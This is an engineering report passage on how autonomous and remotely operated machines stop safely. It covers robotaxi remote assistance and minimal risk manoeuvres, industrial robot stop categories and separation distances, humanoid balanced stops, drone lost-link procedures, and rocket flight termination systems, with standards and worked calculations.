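Both services relied on people elsewhere to get their cars moving. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) uses SAE's terms to distinguish two ways a remote operator may help. In remote assistance, the car drives itself and the operator gives it information or advice, for example by confirming that a junction is clear or drawing a route around an obstacle. In remote driving, the operator steers and brakes in real time, usually with a wheel and pedals.

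A remote operator can often recognise what confuses the software, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light. The operator can also talk to passengers and emergency crews. In the Cruise crash, firefighters told remote staff in Arizona over its voice link to keep the car still while they freed the pedestrian.

Those staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car had already begun to drag her. They could have prevented this only if the car had waited for them. The first clip the car sent lasted three seconds and showed only the collision. A longer one, sent three minutes later, left out the dragging, though at least one operator saw the car pulling over. Koopman finds no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services, which learned of the crash from a bystander. The remote staff described the crash as a "minor collision", and this description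 shaped the company's first response.

An operator who has just connected knows much less than a driver who has been watching the road. Kröger and Brettin list the operator's tasks, which include understanding the scene inside and outside the car, finding out why it stopped, checking that the cause has gone and planning a way back into traffic. Most of the operator's information comes from the car, whose sensors may be why it stopped. Long monotonous periods interrupted by sudden heavy demands also make mistakes more likely.

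Delay matters most in remote driving. If sending the picture to the operator and the command back to the car takes a total of 0.3 seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels about 4 m in that time, before counting the operator's reaction time. At 6 km/h, it travels half a metre. Remote driving is therefore much better suited to moving slowly out of a junction than to merging onto a motorway.

The connection can also fail altogether. A company can use several mobile networks at once, but it does not control the masts or how many other people are using them, and a power cut that stops its cars may also disable masts.

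### Stopping when the connection fails

Brettin and colleagues consider a car that reaches roadworks its driving system cannot handle. A remote operator takes over and starts driving it through, but the connection fails halfway. The driving system is still outside the conditions it was designed for, so there may be nothing on board that can stop the car properly. The car could hit a worker, or brake so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it.

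Many remote-driving systems could brake at this point. Brettin and colleagues argue that a stop made without analysing the surroundings should not be called a "minimal risk manoeuvre". They reason that any manoeuvre may end in a minimal risk condition, but a system can minimise risk only if it can estimate it. Several of them had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the following driver reacted, and concluded that this fallback could be unsafe under their assumptions. A BSI guide to remote operation similarly calls a straight stop "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre in many driving scenarios".

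They propose fitting the car with a dedicated system for the minimal risk manoeuvre and allowing remote driving only where that system could bring the car to an adequate stop. The quality of the connection would then affect how often the car stops, but the car would still have a safe response if the connection were lost. ISO 23793-1, by contrast, treats the manoeuvre as a function of the driving system itself. The drawback of the proposal is that a dedicated system that can handle roadworks needs some of the perception that the driving system lacked there.

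Other researchers have suggested a cheaper approach: the operator always keeps a clear corridor ahead of the car that is long enough for it to stop in. If the car takes half a second to detect the lost connection and then brakes at 4 m/s², the corridor must be about 13 m long at 30 km/h and 31 m at 50 km/h. This protects people ahead of the car but not the driver behind it.

The argument is partly about terminology, since SAE already classes a stop after a lost remote connection as failure mitigation. But the terminology matters in practice because Germany's new regulation on remotely driven vehicles requires a function for minimal risk manoeuvres without specifying its design in detail, so a manufacturer might claim that blind braking is enough. One of the paper's authors works for Vay, a remote-driving company, and so has an interest in the outcome. However, a stricter definition would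 make his company's task harder.

The hydraulic brake that Beyerer and colleagues built is a borderline case because it brakes blindly, but at a pressure based on the car's last view of the road. Assessing the surroundings isn't sufficient either, since the car in the Cruise crash assessed them incorrectly.

### Leaving the stopped condition

Most research on these manoeuvres covers only what happens until the car stops. In their August 2026 paper, Kröger and Brettin ask what should happen next, and their answer depends heavily on why the car stopped. They sort 27 reasons for stopping into three groups. The first group is problems within the operational design domain, such as a crash, a hardware fault, a lost radio link or sudden ice. The second is cases where the car reaches the limits of that domain. The third is events the designers did not foresee or allow for, including unexpected behaviour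 by passengers.

For five of the reasons, they drew "scenario trees" in two brainstorming sessions with up to eight knowledgeable participants. A tree starts with a cause, such as a failure of the car's internal power supply, and branches at each yes-or-no question until it reaches an outcome. In most cases, the car could begin its manoeuvre safely and reach a stop. In others, it would have kept driving in breach of traffic rules or its own design limits. This led the researchers to ask whether someone outside the car needs to monitor it continuously.

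Once the car has stopped, the operator has to choose between leaving it there, sending it back into traffic, and letting it "limp" to a better place with reduced capabilities. If the car is in a motorway lane, the operator is under strong pressure to move it, but the connection may drop during the attempt, the fault may make the car swerve into a faster lane, or the movement may surprise drivers who expected it to stay still. On a hard shoulder, the operator usually has more time, but rejoining fast traffic can be more dangerous than staying, even when the original problem has gone. The operator may have two options that both carry an unacceptable risk.

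Kröger and Brettin conclude that current rules leave this stage largely unspecified. The EU lets a fully automated vehicle leave its stopped condition only once the vehicle's self-checks, an operator, or both confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. ISO 23793-1 always requires a person to be involved before normal operation resumes. German rules have the operator check and approve manoeuvres that the car proposes. But they found no detailed instructions for a car whose fault remains or that has lost only part of its capability, such as its backup power supply.

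The EU allows a move at up to 6 km/h, but this fills only a small part of the gap, because a car would need 20 minutes at that speed to reach a motorway exit 2 km away.

The scenario trees assign no probabilities, so they cannot show how often any of these situations occurs. They come from a small group and cover only privately used cars, which leaves out the problem of many robotaxis stopping together. Still, they convincingly show that an operator needs to know more than that the car has stopped in order to act.

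Kröger and Brettin suggest that a car should perhaps not drive on roads where its fallback would leave it in an unacceptable position that nobody could resolve. This demanding condition could have kept robotaxis in Wuhan off elevated roads that have no shoulder, even though the cars could drive on them well when nothing was wrong.

### Counting the risk of a stop

Regulations make standstill the default for good reasons. A car that cannot detect its surroundings properly does less damage standing still than moving, and stopping gives people time to work out what is wrong. Stopping is also easier to engineer and test than driving on with a fault. The police reported no injuries among the passengers of at least 100 cars in Wuhan. In the Cruise crash, the worst decision was to start moving again after stopping.

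Stopping can injure people. In June 2022, as IEEE Spectrum describes, a Cruise robotaxi braked hard halfway through a left turn because it wrongly predicted that an oncoming car would turn. The other car hit it, injuring passengers in both. Needless stops can also block traffic. In February 2023, a Waymo car held up a San Francisco street because a back door was not fully closed.

Kröger and Brettin cite an earlier argument by Gyllenhammar and colleagues that a minimal risk condition is acceptable only if one considers how often the car stops, how dangerous the position is and how quickly someone resolves the situation. For *n* stops, the expected number of crashes is roughly

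*n* × (*m* + *r*₁*t*₁ + *r*₂*t*₂),

where *m* is the chance of a crash while the car moves to the shoulder, *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the chances per minute that another vehicle hits it in the lane and on the shoulder, and *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the minutes it spends in each place.

The following comparison uses hypothetical figures. Let *r*₁ be 1 in 5,000 and *r*₂ be 1 in 100,000. Suppose there are three designs, and vehicles of each design drive a total of 100,000 hours on motorways.

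| Design | Stops | Time in lane | Time on shoulder | Risk of moving to shoulder | Expected crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops in its lane and waits for a crew | 10 | 30 min | none | none | 0.060 |
| Pulls over at the slightest doubt | 100 | none | 60 min | 1 in 10,000 | 0.070 |
| Stops in its lane, then limps to the shoulder with remote help | 10 | 5 min | 60 min | 1 in 2,000 | 0.021 |

The cautious design always reaches the shoulder, but it has the most expected crashes because it stops ten times as often as the others. A regulator who looked only at where vehicles stop would still prefer it. The other two designs stop equally often, so counting stops would miss that remote help cuts expected crashes by about two-thirds. The comparison treats all crashes as equally severe and ignores delays to ambulances. Accounting for either would make stopping in a lane look worse.

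By the same figures, a car that waits in its lane for 30 minutes has a 0.6% chance of being hit, so driving on to the next exit is safer only if the risk of a crash on the way is lower than that. Driving on would almost certainly be riskier for a car with a blinded forward sensor, but it might be safer for one that had lost only its backup power supply. In the Cruise crash, the software could not have made this comparison properly because it did not detect that moving would injure someone. Standstill is therefore the right default for a car that cannot estimate the risk of moving, but a record of successful stops is weak evidence that a fleet is safe.

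The advantage of remote help also depends on the stops being spread out. If all ten cars stop at once and a single operator needs five minutes for each, the cars spend an average of 27.5 minutes in their lanes instead of five. The expected number of crashes then rises from 0.021 to 0.066, slightly more than if each car waited in its lane half an hour for a crew.

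## How robots are stopped

A factory robot rarely has traffic behind it, so it can usually stop where it is. Its designers mainly have to decide when to cut the power and how far away people must be when the stop begins.

### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. IEC 61800-5-2, a standard for motor drives, defines functions that can carry out these stops.

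| Category | What happens | Power to the motors afterwards | Drive function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off at once, and the machine coasts or its brakes stop it | Off | Safe torque off |
| 1 | The motors brake the machine, then the power goes off | Off | Safe stop 1 |
| 2 | The motors brake the machine and hold it in place | On | Safe stop 2 |

Safe torque off prevents the drive from turning the motor but leaves the drive connected to the mains, so an electrician still has to isolate it before touching the wiring. Safe stop 2 includes a monitor that cuts the torque if the motor moves from its stopping position.

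A category 0 stop, which cuts the power, depends on the fewest parts, but the arm may leave its programmed path and hit something before it stops. Cutting the power can also be slower than stopping under power. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) describes an arm that holds its last position under power when cameras detect a person too close. The arm stopped in less than 86 ms on average, compared with an assumed 400 ms for cutting the power. The paper concludes that a collision is impossible, but average stopping times cannot show that, and the measured times exclude the delay before the system reported the person.

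ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, allows only categories 0 and 1. It excludes category 2 because a control fault could move the motors while someone is reaching into the machine to free a trapped colleague. The choice between categories 0 and 1 depends on the machine. A saw blade that would coast for a minute needs category 1 so that its motor can brake it much sooner. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) reports that the emergency stop on the UR10e, a common robot arm, is a category 1 stop that keeps the arm on its planned path. The arm uses category 0 only when it exceeds a limit or detects a fault.

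### From the button to the brake

In a typical robot cell, a category 1 emergency stop works as follows:

1. A person presses the red button, which latches and forces two electrical contacts open. Current normally flows through both, so a cut wire has the same effect as a press.
2. A safety relay or fail-safe controller reads the two contacts separately. If only one opens, it still stops the robot and then blocks a restart until someone repairs the fault.
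3. The controller orders the drives to brake and starts a timer.
4. When the arm stands still or the timer runs out, the controller activates safe torque off. Some machines instead open two contactors, which are heavy-duty switches, in series. The second one still cuts the power if the first has welded shut.
5. The spring-loaded brakes also lose their current and engage.
6. To restart, someone releases the button, resets the system and gives a separate start command.

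The timer guards against the drives failing to brake. With a half-second setting, an arm moving at 2 m/s could travel another metre under power, so some drives also check that the motor is slowing and cut the torque early if it isn't.

An emergency stop works only if someone notices the danger and can reach the button. If that takes one second, a robot arm moving at 2 m/s travels 2 m before the stop signal is sent. ISO 13850 therefore treats the emergency stop as a supplement to other protection.

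### Protective stops

A safeguard, such as a gate switch, a laser scanner or a light curtain (a row of light beams across an opening), triggers a protective stop. The stop can use any of the three categories. Category 2 is often the most practical, because the robot can continue as soon as the person leaves the area.

Automatic restart is safe only if the sensor can detect that the person has left. A light curtain detects someone crossing it but not someone standing behind it, so a worker has to check the area and reset the system. A scanner that covers the whole floor around the robot can allow an automatic restart.

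ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, received a new edition in 2025. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the 2011 edition. The new edition renames the category 2 protective stop "monitored standstill" and adds functions that limit a robot's stopping time and stopping distance. With such a limit, a robot that picks up a heavy part must slow down if it could not otherwise stop within the limit. Manufacturers of robots without these functions must measure stopping times and distances at 33%, 66% and 100% of maximum speed, load and reach. The measurements now include category 2 stops.

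The new edition also replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application." This is sensible because an arm that is harmless with a soft gripper is dangerous with a knife.

### Speed and separation monitoring

Many robots now work without a fence and slow down or stop as people approach. The method is called speed and separation monitoring. It was set out in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 now covers it. The robot must stop before a person can reach it, which requires a separation of at least

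*S* = *v*ₕ(*T*ᵣ + *T*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*T*ᵣ + *B* + *C* + *Z*ₕ + *Z*ᵣ.

Here

- *v*ₕ is the person's speed towards the robot and *v*ᵣ the robot's speed towards the person,
- *T*ᵣ is the time from detecting the person to the start of braking,
- *T*ₛ is the time from the start of braking to standstill,
- *B* is the robot's braking distance,
- *C* is the intrusion distance, which is how far a part of the body can reach past the point where the sensor detects the person,
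- *Z*ₕ and *Z*ᵣ are the uncertainties in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

*Safe physical HRI* (2019) reports a robot arm that took 0.1 s to react and 0.43 s to stop. As an example, this robot arm could be moving at 1.5 m/s towards a person walking at 1.6 m/s, the standard assumed speed. A scanner near the floor would detect the person's legs but not the person's outstretched arm, so the example allows 0.85 m for reach.

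| Part of the distance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks until the robot stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.43) | 0.85 m |
| Robot moves before braking | 1.5 × 0.1 | 0.15 m |
| Robot brakes | 1.5 × 0.43 / 2 | 0.32 m |
| Intrusion distance | assumed | 0.85 m |
| Position uncertainties | assumed | 0.10 m |
| Total | | 2.27 m |

The robot covers only about a fifth of this distance. Better brakes would still help, because the person would have less time to walk. A sensor that could detect hands as well as legs might save even more space. The distance given by the formula does not protect someone who runs, because at 3 m/s a person would cover another 0.74 m before the robot stopped.

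If the robot slows to 0.25 m/s, it can stop in about 0.07 s and the required distance falls to 1.26 m. It therefore makes sense to slow the robot gradually as a person approaches. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a scanner with an outer warning field and an inner protective field. The robot runs at full speed when both fields are empty and stops when someone enters the inner one. When someone is only in the outer field, the robot's speed increases linearly with their distance. If the fields of the robot in the example ended at 2.3 m and 1.3 m, it would move at half speed when the person was 1.8 m away.

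The robot's direction of travel also matters. A robot retreating at 2 m/s from a person walking toward it at 1.6 m/s widens the gap, but the gap starts to close once the robot brakes below the person's speed. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) therefore predicts the smallest distance during the stop instead of using only the distance at the start.

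These calculations can make fenceless robots quite productive. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), the system surrounds each link of the arm with a sphere that grows with the link's speed, and recalculates the spheres every 0.1 s. Stopping and slowing down for people added 11% to the total production time. A person can walk 16 cm between calculations, so the reaction time has to include that delay.

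Most of the remaining gains depend on recognising people more precisely. This usually means using a learned detector, which brings the difficulties of putting AI in the stop path. NVIDIA offers a design that adds fixed cameras in the building to the robot's own sensors, and claims that this lets robots work near people more efficiently. A fixed camera could detect someone behind a shelf before the robot can, but the stop would then also depend on the link between the camera and the robot.

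### Robots on wheels

The main standard for driverless trucks in factories and warehouses is ISO 3691-4. The truck has to stop within the range of the sensors that detect people, and its brakes have to engage if the power fails. A truck that travels at 2 m/s, reacts in 0.3 s and brakes at 1.5 m/s² needs about 1.9 m to stop, but at 0.5 m/s it needs only 0.23 m. Trucks therefore commonly switch to a shorter protective field at low speed, so that they can drive through a narrow aisle or up to a shelf without stopping. Braking harder would allow a shorter field but might throw the load off.

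A wheeled robot with an arm is harder to place within the standards. ISO is drafting a separate standard, ISO 26058-1, for industrial mobile robots that are not trucks. In the United States, the third part of the R15.08 standard completed a series on such robots in September 2026. It covers the duties of the companies that use them, according to Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026).

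### Legged robots

A walking robot falls over when it loses power, whereas a wheeled one can stay upright. This used to matter only in laboratories. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) reports that makers shipped about 2,500 humanoids in 2024 and cites a market forecast of around 82,000 for 2026.

A walking robot is always partly falling forwards, so freezing its joints doesn't stop it safely. In the simplest model of walking, a robot moving at speed *v* with its centre of mass at height *h* can stop in one step only if it places its foot about *v*√(*h*/*g*) ahead of its centre of mass, where *g* is 9.8 m/s². For a small humanoid with *h* = 0.7 m, this distance is 27 cm at 1 m/s and 80 cm at 3 m/s. The longer distance is probably too far for one step, so the robot would need several. If the stop signal arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot first has to put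 that foot down in the right place.

Siemens researchers built a conventional safety system around a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to find out which part of the system they could not certify. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a 3 m by 1.5 m cell with a light curtain across its open side. The curtain, emergency stop button and fail-safe controller are all standard certified products. In an ordinary machine, the controller would open two contactors to cut the power. Here it sends a radio message instead, and the robot's own software has to bring it to a balanced standstill. Nobody has established how often that software fails, and it runs on a computer that isn't rated for safety functions.

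The robot took between 0.3 and 1.0 s to stop after receiving the message. The researchers estimated a worst case of about 1.1 s for the whole chain, assuming a radio delay of 39 ms. But their system tolerates a delay of up to 192 ms before it treats the connection as lost, which raises the total to about 1.27 s. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 2 m in that time, more than the width of the cell, and the robot may also be walking towards the curtain.

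Ding and colleagues also interrupted the radio link in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a stable standstill every time, within 0.5 to 1.3 s. The twelve successes are encouraging, but they would not be surprising even if the robot fell in one out of ten attempts.

The balanced standstill has been tentatively compared to a category 1 stop, but it fits category 2 better because the power stays on to keep the robot upright. If it is a category 2 stop, it cannot serve as an emergency stop under ISO 13850. A category 0 stop that makes the robot fall on someone cannot serve as one either.

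A maker can avoid this conflict by having the robot sit or kneel before the power goes off. Neither posture needs balancing, so the stop is a true category 1 stop. However, the robot has to keep its balance until it has finished sitting down, and if that takes two seconds, a person can walk more than 3 m in the meantime. Another precaution is to keep people out of the area where the robot could fall, as the Siemens cell is meant to do. This protects them even if the balancing software fails, but it gives up much of the advantage of a robot built to work in spaces designed for people.

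#### When an upright stop is impossible

Sometimes a humanoid robot cannot stop upright, and a deliberate fall may do less harm than a failed attempt. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) applies the minimal risk condition to this problem, using a learned monitor to predict whether the robot can still reach a safe stop.

*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) trained a G1 humanoid robot to stop from many kinds of movement. One network estimates the probability that a stop will succeed. A second estimates whether the robot can come to rest before it tilts or sinks too far. The robot tries to stop upright only if both networks have given favourable estimates for the last five control steps, or 0.1 s. Otherwise, its joints go into a damping mode, in which they resist movement but no longer hold the robot up.

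In simulation, the robot stopped upright in 96.4% of 179,650 attempts that started from unfamiliar human movements. The success rate stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 m/s and fell at higher speeds.

Deciding whether to attempt a stop is harder. In a separate simulated test with 16,161 stops, 797 attempts would have ended in a fall. The two networks wrongly approved only 31 of these, but they rejected 1,491 stops that would have succeeded. The robot would therefore collapse deliberately 2,257 times to avoid 766 failed stops. This reduces the total harm only if a deliberate collapse does less than about a third as much harm as a failed stop. Damping is a very simple way to fall, and the researchers left the design of a better one to others.

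The method was also tested in 150 trials on a real robot. It failed in 5 of 90 trials with the three easiest movements and in 28 of 30 with the hardest. The robot's posture was not recorded, and falls were inferred from the outputs of the same two networks, so the trials are not an independent check. The method also cannot tell when the robot should keep moving briefly because it will soon be able to stop.

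#### The draft standard

No published ISO standard covers self-balancing robots yet. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, the one for driverless trucks excludes them, and ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, would set safety requirements for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have legs or wheels. It would apply only in workplaces closed to the public and would exclude robots that a person steers. A second part would cover how companies integrate the robots into workplaces.

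In June 2026, ISO listed the text as a committee draft under consultation, still an early stage. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, says development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. Publication is therefore unlikely before mid-2028. By then, tens of thousands of humanoids designed without the standard may be in use.

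### Stopping with a load or in the middle of a task

A robot may also have to stop when nothing is wrong with it, for example because an operator withdraws its permission to continue or the permission expires. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) argues that engineers should treat lost permission differently from a fault or a hazard, because stopping halfway through a physical action can create new risks.

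Suppose a robot arm is carrying a 20 kg casting over a workbench. If a person walks in, the robot should stop immediately and keep its grip. If someone presses the emergency stop, the brakes lock the arm and the gripper must hold the casting without power, for instance with a spring. If the robot only loses its authorisation, it should probably put the casting down at the nearest safe place and then stop. Holding the casting over the bench would leave a hazard for whoever has to remove it.

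ISO 10218:2025 covers part of this problem, though it can't specify where a particular robot should put a casting. Hartmann and colleagues note that the standard requires a robot to hold its position safely after a power failure and addresses the dangers of gravity and stored energy.

Gill-Lakhowal recommends that companies approve an exit for each stage of a task, and test the exits by withdrawing authorisation at random moments. Companies should also record how quickly the withdrawal reaches the motors. Industrial control standards may already provide some of these exits. PackML, for instance, defines separate machine states for a controlled stop and a rapid abort.

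An approved exit lets the robot keep acting after it has lost permission to act. If the exit is vaguely defined, a robot told to stop could finish its whole task, and that would count as a safe exit. A sensible rule would limit the robot to a fixed list of movements and set a time limit, such as five seconds to put down a casting, after which a protective stop takes over. The emergency stop has to work throughout.

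### The EU Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027, machines sold in the European Union must comply with Regulation 2023/1230, which replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. It has specific rules for safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", such as a person detector that keeps learning after the robot is installed.

An independent body must assess such a safety function before the machine goes on sale; the manufacturer's own declaration that it complies is not enough. The manufacturer must set limits for the safety function, and neither the machine's learning nor its operators may change the settings in a way that could create a hazard. The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. It must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and this data must be kept for a year. People must be able to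 correct the machine at any time.

It is less clear whether these rules cover a network that does not learn after it leaves the factory. Most person detectors work this way, since retraining would invalidate much of their test evidence. Industry groups warned more generally in *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025) that different parties might interpret some of the new requirements differently. IBF Solutions, a consultancy, reports that the groups wanted to delay the AI provisions by at least 24 months.

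The January date still stands under the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the Omnibus spares machines with high-risk AI from having to meet the technical requirements of both the Machinery Regulation and the EU's AI Act. The European Commission must now write the AI Act's requirements into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

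The Machinery Regulation's rules on self-evolving safety functions apply from January 2027, but the additional AI requirements may not arrive until about 18 months later. Harmonised standards for meeting the Regulation's existing rules are not yet available. Until they are, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act where these cover the same requirements. Robot makers can avoid much of this uncertainty by using a conventional scanner to trigger the stop and machine learning only to slow the robot earlier.

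## Aircraft and drones, which cannot simply halt

An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air and wait, as a robot arm can when it stops with a casting in its gripper until someone takes the load away. The aeroplane stays up only while air flows over its wings, so it falls if it slows down too much.

Multirotor drones, which hang from several propellers, are an exception. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe one that stopped in the air from over 100 km/h without crossing a virtual fence. For a fighter jet, the same researchers replaced the stop with a level turn through 180 degrees. In a steady turn at speed *V* and bank angle *φ*, the radius is

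*R* = *V*²/(*g* tan *φ*),

where *g* is 9.8 m/s². A jet flying at 200 m/s and banking at 60 degrees needs a radius of about 2.4 km, and the half-circle takes 37 seconds. It therefore has to start turning at least 2.4 km before the fence. Afterwards it is still flying at 200 m/s, only in a safer direction.

### What replaces standstill

The table lists the main alternatives, starting with those that need the most equipment to be working.

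| Fallback | What must still work | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion to another airfield | Propulsion, flight controls, navigation and a means of landing | May take an hour |
| Return to a set point | The same, but for a shorter and better-known trip | The route may cross hills, traffic or people |
| Hover | Nearly all rotors, balance sensors and a source of position | The battery lasts only minutes |
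| Controlled descent | Flight controls and balance sensors; an aeroplane can glide without its engine | Little choice of landing place |
| Parachute | A trigger, an intact canopy and enough height | Drifts with the wind |
| Deliberate crash or destruction | A receiver or onboard unit, its battery and the device that ends the flight | Loses the aircraft and drops debris |

The best choice can change during a flight. Suppose a delivery drone is 3 km from home with 300 seconds of battery left. Flying at 15 m/s, it needs 200 seconds to return in still air, but a 6 m/s headwind raises that to 333 seconds. It should then land nearby while it still has power to choose the spot.

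The simplest fallbacks, cutting the motors and opening a parachute, also endanger different people. If a drone flying at 30 m/s cuts its motors at a height of 120 m, it falls for about 5 seconds and lands up to 150 m ahead. Under a parachute that sinks at 5 m/s, it lands much more gently but takes 24 seconds to come down, and a 10 m/s wind carries it 240 m in that time.

### When the radio link fails

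Most large drones have an autopilot that keeps them flying when they lose contact with their remote crew. A typical military or large civil drone then follows a lost-link procedure:

1. A timer measures how long the drone has gone without a valid message. Short gaps are normal, for example when a banking wing blocks the antenna, so the drone carries on until the timer runs out.
2. The drone warns air traffic control. In the United States, its transponder switches to code 7400, which means "lost link".
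3. It climbs or circles to regain contact. The radio horizon in kilometres is about 4.1 times the square root of the height in metres, so climbing from 1,000 m to 4,000 m extends it from 130 km to 260 km.
4. If that fails, it flies a route that the crew loaded earlier, usually to a holding point away from towns and traffic. Controllers know the route and can keep other aircraft clear.
5. When a time or fuel limit arrives, it lands automatically if it can. Otherwise it goes to a place where the crew has planned for it to crash.

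If the link returns, the crew checks the drone's position and settings before taking control again.

The crew must keep the route up to date, because a path that was clear at take-off may later lead through a storm or a mountain. The procedure can also fail, as it did in August 2010 when a US Navy Fire Scout helicopter drone lost its link in Maryland. It should have returned to base, but because of a software fault it flew into restricted airspace near Washington before its operators regained control.

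Simpler drones have no autopilot to carry out such a procedure. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (RCC 319, 2025) sets rules for vehicles that fly over US test ranges. If a drone without an autopilot loses its control link, it must become unstable and fall inside an evacuated area, because a stable aircraft with nobody in control could fly much further.

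### How jamming exploits the default

A lost-link procedure is predictable so that controllers and other pilots can plan around it, but an enemy can exploit that predictability. Jamming the link makes a surveillance drone leave its target, and anyone who has watched earlier flights may know its route home. If the enemy also sends false satellite-navigation signals, the drone can follow its procedure correctly and still end up in the wrong place.

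In 2011, Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone largely intact. An Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that specialists had jammed its communications link to force it onto autopilot and then misled its navigation so that it landed in Iran. US officials blamed a malfunction, and nobody has independently confirmed the engineer's account.

Directional antennas, rapid frequency changes or a second, satellite link can make the drone's link harder to jam. Designers can also give the drone navigation that does not rely on satellites, and crews can vary the return routes. A good inertial system, which calculates position from the aircraft's own movements, drifts by roughly 2 km in an hour. That is accurate enough to reach a holding area but not to land on a runway.

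Another option is to let the drone continue its task without a link. An attacker then cannot end the mission just by jamming the link, but jamming prevents the drone's own crew from recalling it, which is much more serious if the drone is armed.

Jamming is even more dangerous if loss of signal ends the flight. RCC 319 allows a fail-safe that destroys or crashes the vehicle when its receiver gets no signal for a set time, so an attacker could trigger it by drowning out the signal, without imitating a command. The standard lets designers connect two receivers so that neither acts unless both have lost the signal. If each receiver failed independently in one flight in 1,000, both would fail in one flight in a million. But a jammer that covers both receivers defeats this protection. On drones with two separate uplinks, the fail-safe can be set to act only when both are lost, so an attacker would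 have to jam both at once.

### Flight termination

A flight termination system keeps a failing vehicle, or its debris, away from places the range must protect. On a rocket, it stops the thrust and usually breaks open the propellant tanks or the casing of a solid-fuel motor, but it must not detonate the propellant. For an aircraft, RCC 319 suggests that moving the control surfaces to cause a loss of control may be better than using explosives. The aircraft must then be unable to glide, and a helicopter must be unable to descend on its freely spinning rotor. Nobody can reverse termination once it has started.

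This is the closest flight comes to a dead stop, and it is acceptable mainly because the range has cleared the area below. The same response to a failure over a city could kill people.

The system has to work when the rest of the vehicle has failed, so its main power must be independent of the vehicle's. The system normally has two redundant chains with separate batteries, cables and connectors, placed so that damage in one spot does not disable both. No single failure may prevent termination. The radio signal must have at least four times the field strength the receiver needs, over 95% of the directions around the vehicle. The receiver must accept an "arm" command before it accepts a "terminate" command.

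Drones with an autopilot can use their ordinary control link as the second way to end the flight, but the independent termination link takes priority and the ordinary link must not be able to override it.

RCC 319 requires flight termination systems to have a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 at 95% confidence. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take about 3,000 terminations in a row without a failure, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is just under 5%. No one destroys that many rockets for a test, so a system counts as meeting the target if it follows the standard's design rules and passes its component tests and pre-flight checks. The 0.999 figure is therefore a design target that no one has confirmed by measurement.

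Other ranges use the standard too. SSC's *Esrange FTS Range Approval Process* applies it, with minor changes, at the Swedish Space Corporation's launch site.

#### From range officers to onboard rules

For decades, a range safety officer watched the rocket's track and sent any command to destroy it. Most US ranges accept a delay of up to 250 milliseconds between the command and the termination action. The tracking system, the displays and the officer add more time before the command is sent.

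A short delay in stopping a rocket's engines matters because the place where the rocket would land moves much faster than the rocket. Suppose a rocket is 20 km up and climbing at 45 degrees at about 700 m/s. If its engines stopped, it would land about 66 km away, ignoring air resistance. If they ran for one more second, accelerating the rocket along its path at 20 m/s², the landing point would move nearly 4 km further. A three-second delay needs a margin of about 12 km before the edge of a protected area, while a 250-millisecond delay needs about 1 km.

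An autonomous flight termination unit can end a flight without an officer or a radio command. SpaceX's Falcon 9 first flew with one as its primary system in 2017. The unit calculates the rocket's position and speed and compares them with limits that engineers loaded before launch. Under RCC 319, the unit must end the flight if the rocket violates these limits, behaves erratically or starts to break up.

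The unit must have at least two independent tracking sources, such as satellite navigation and inertial sensors, and tracking must not drop out for more than three seconds. Independent specialists must check its software, and check it again after any change. A separate circuit can end the flight if the unit's processors stop working. The power fail-safe must act while the unit can still respond. For example, if the unit can withstand a power loss of only 1 millisecond, the fail-safe must trigger after half a millisecond.

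The Range Commanders Council requires operators to get specific approval for each mission, vehicle and range before replacing the officer's command link with an autonomous unit. An FAA advisory circular in the Federal Register (2025) describes an accepted way for commercial launch companies to build a single-use termination system, but it does not cover the software inside autonomous units.

The first full test of SpaceX's Starship, on 20 April 2023, showed that sending a destruct command on time does not ensure that the vehicle breaks up on time. The rocket lost engines, then control, and began to tumble over the Gulf of Mexico. According to SpaceX, the autonomous system issued the destruct command and all the detonators fired as expected, but the vehicle broke up only after an unexpected delay, which Elon Musk put at about 40 seconds. The explosives had done too little damage to break it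 up sooner. SpaceX strengthened the system and tested it again before the next flight.

### Auto GCAS

A fighter jet diving towards a hill needs an equally fast response that keeps it flying. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), fitted to many F-16s, takes over for a few seconds and then returns control to the pilot. It is an example of runtime assurance in which the supervised controller is the pilot.

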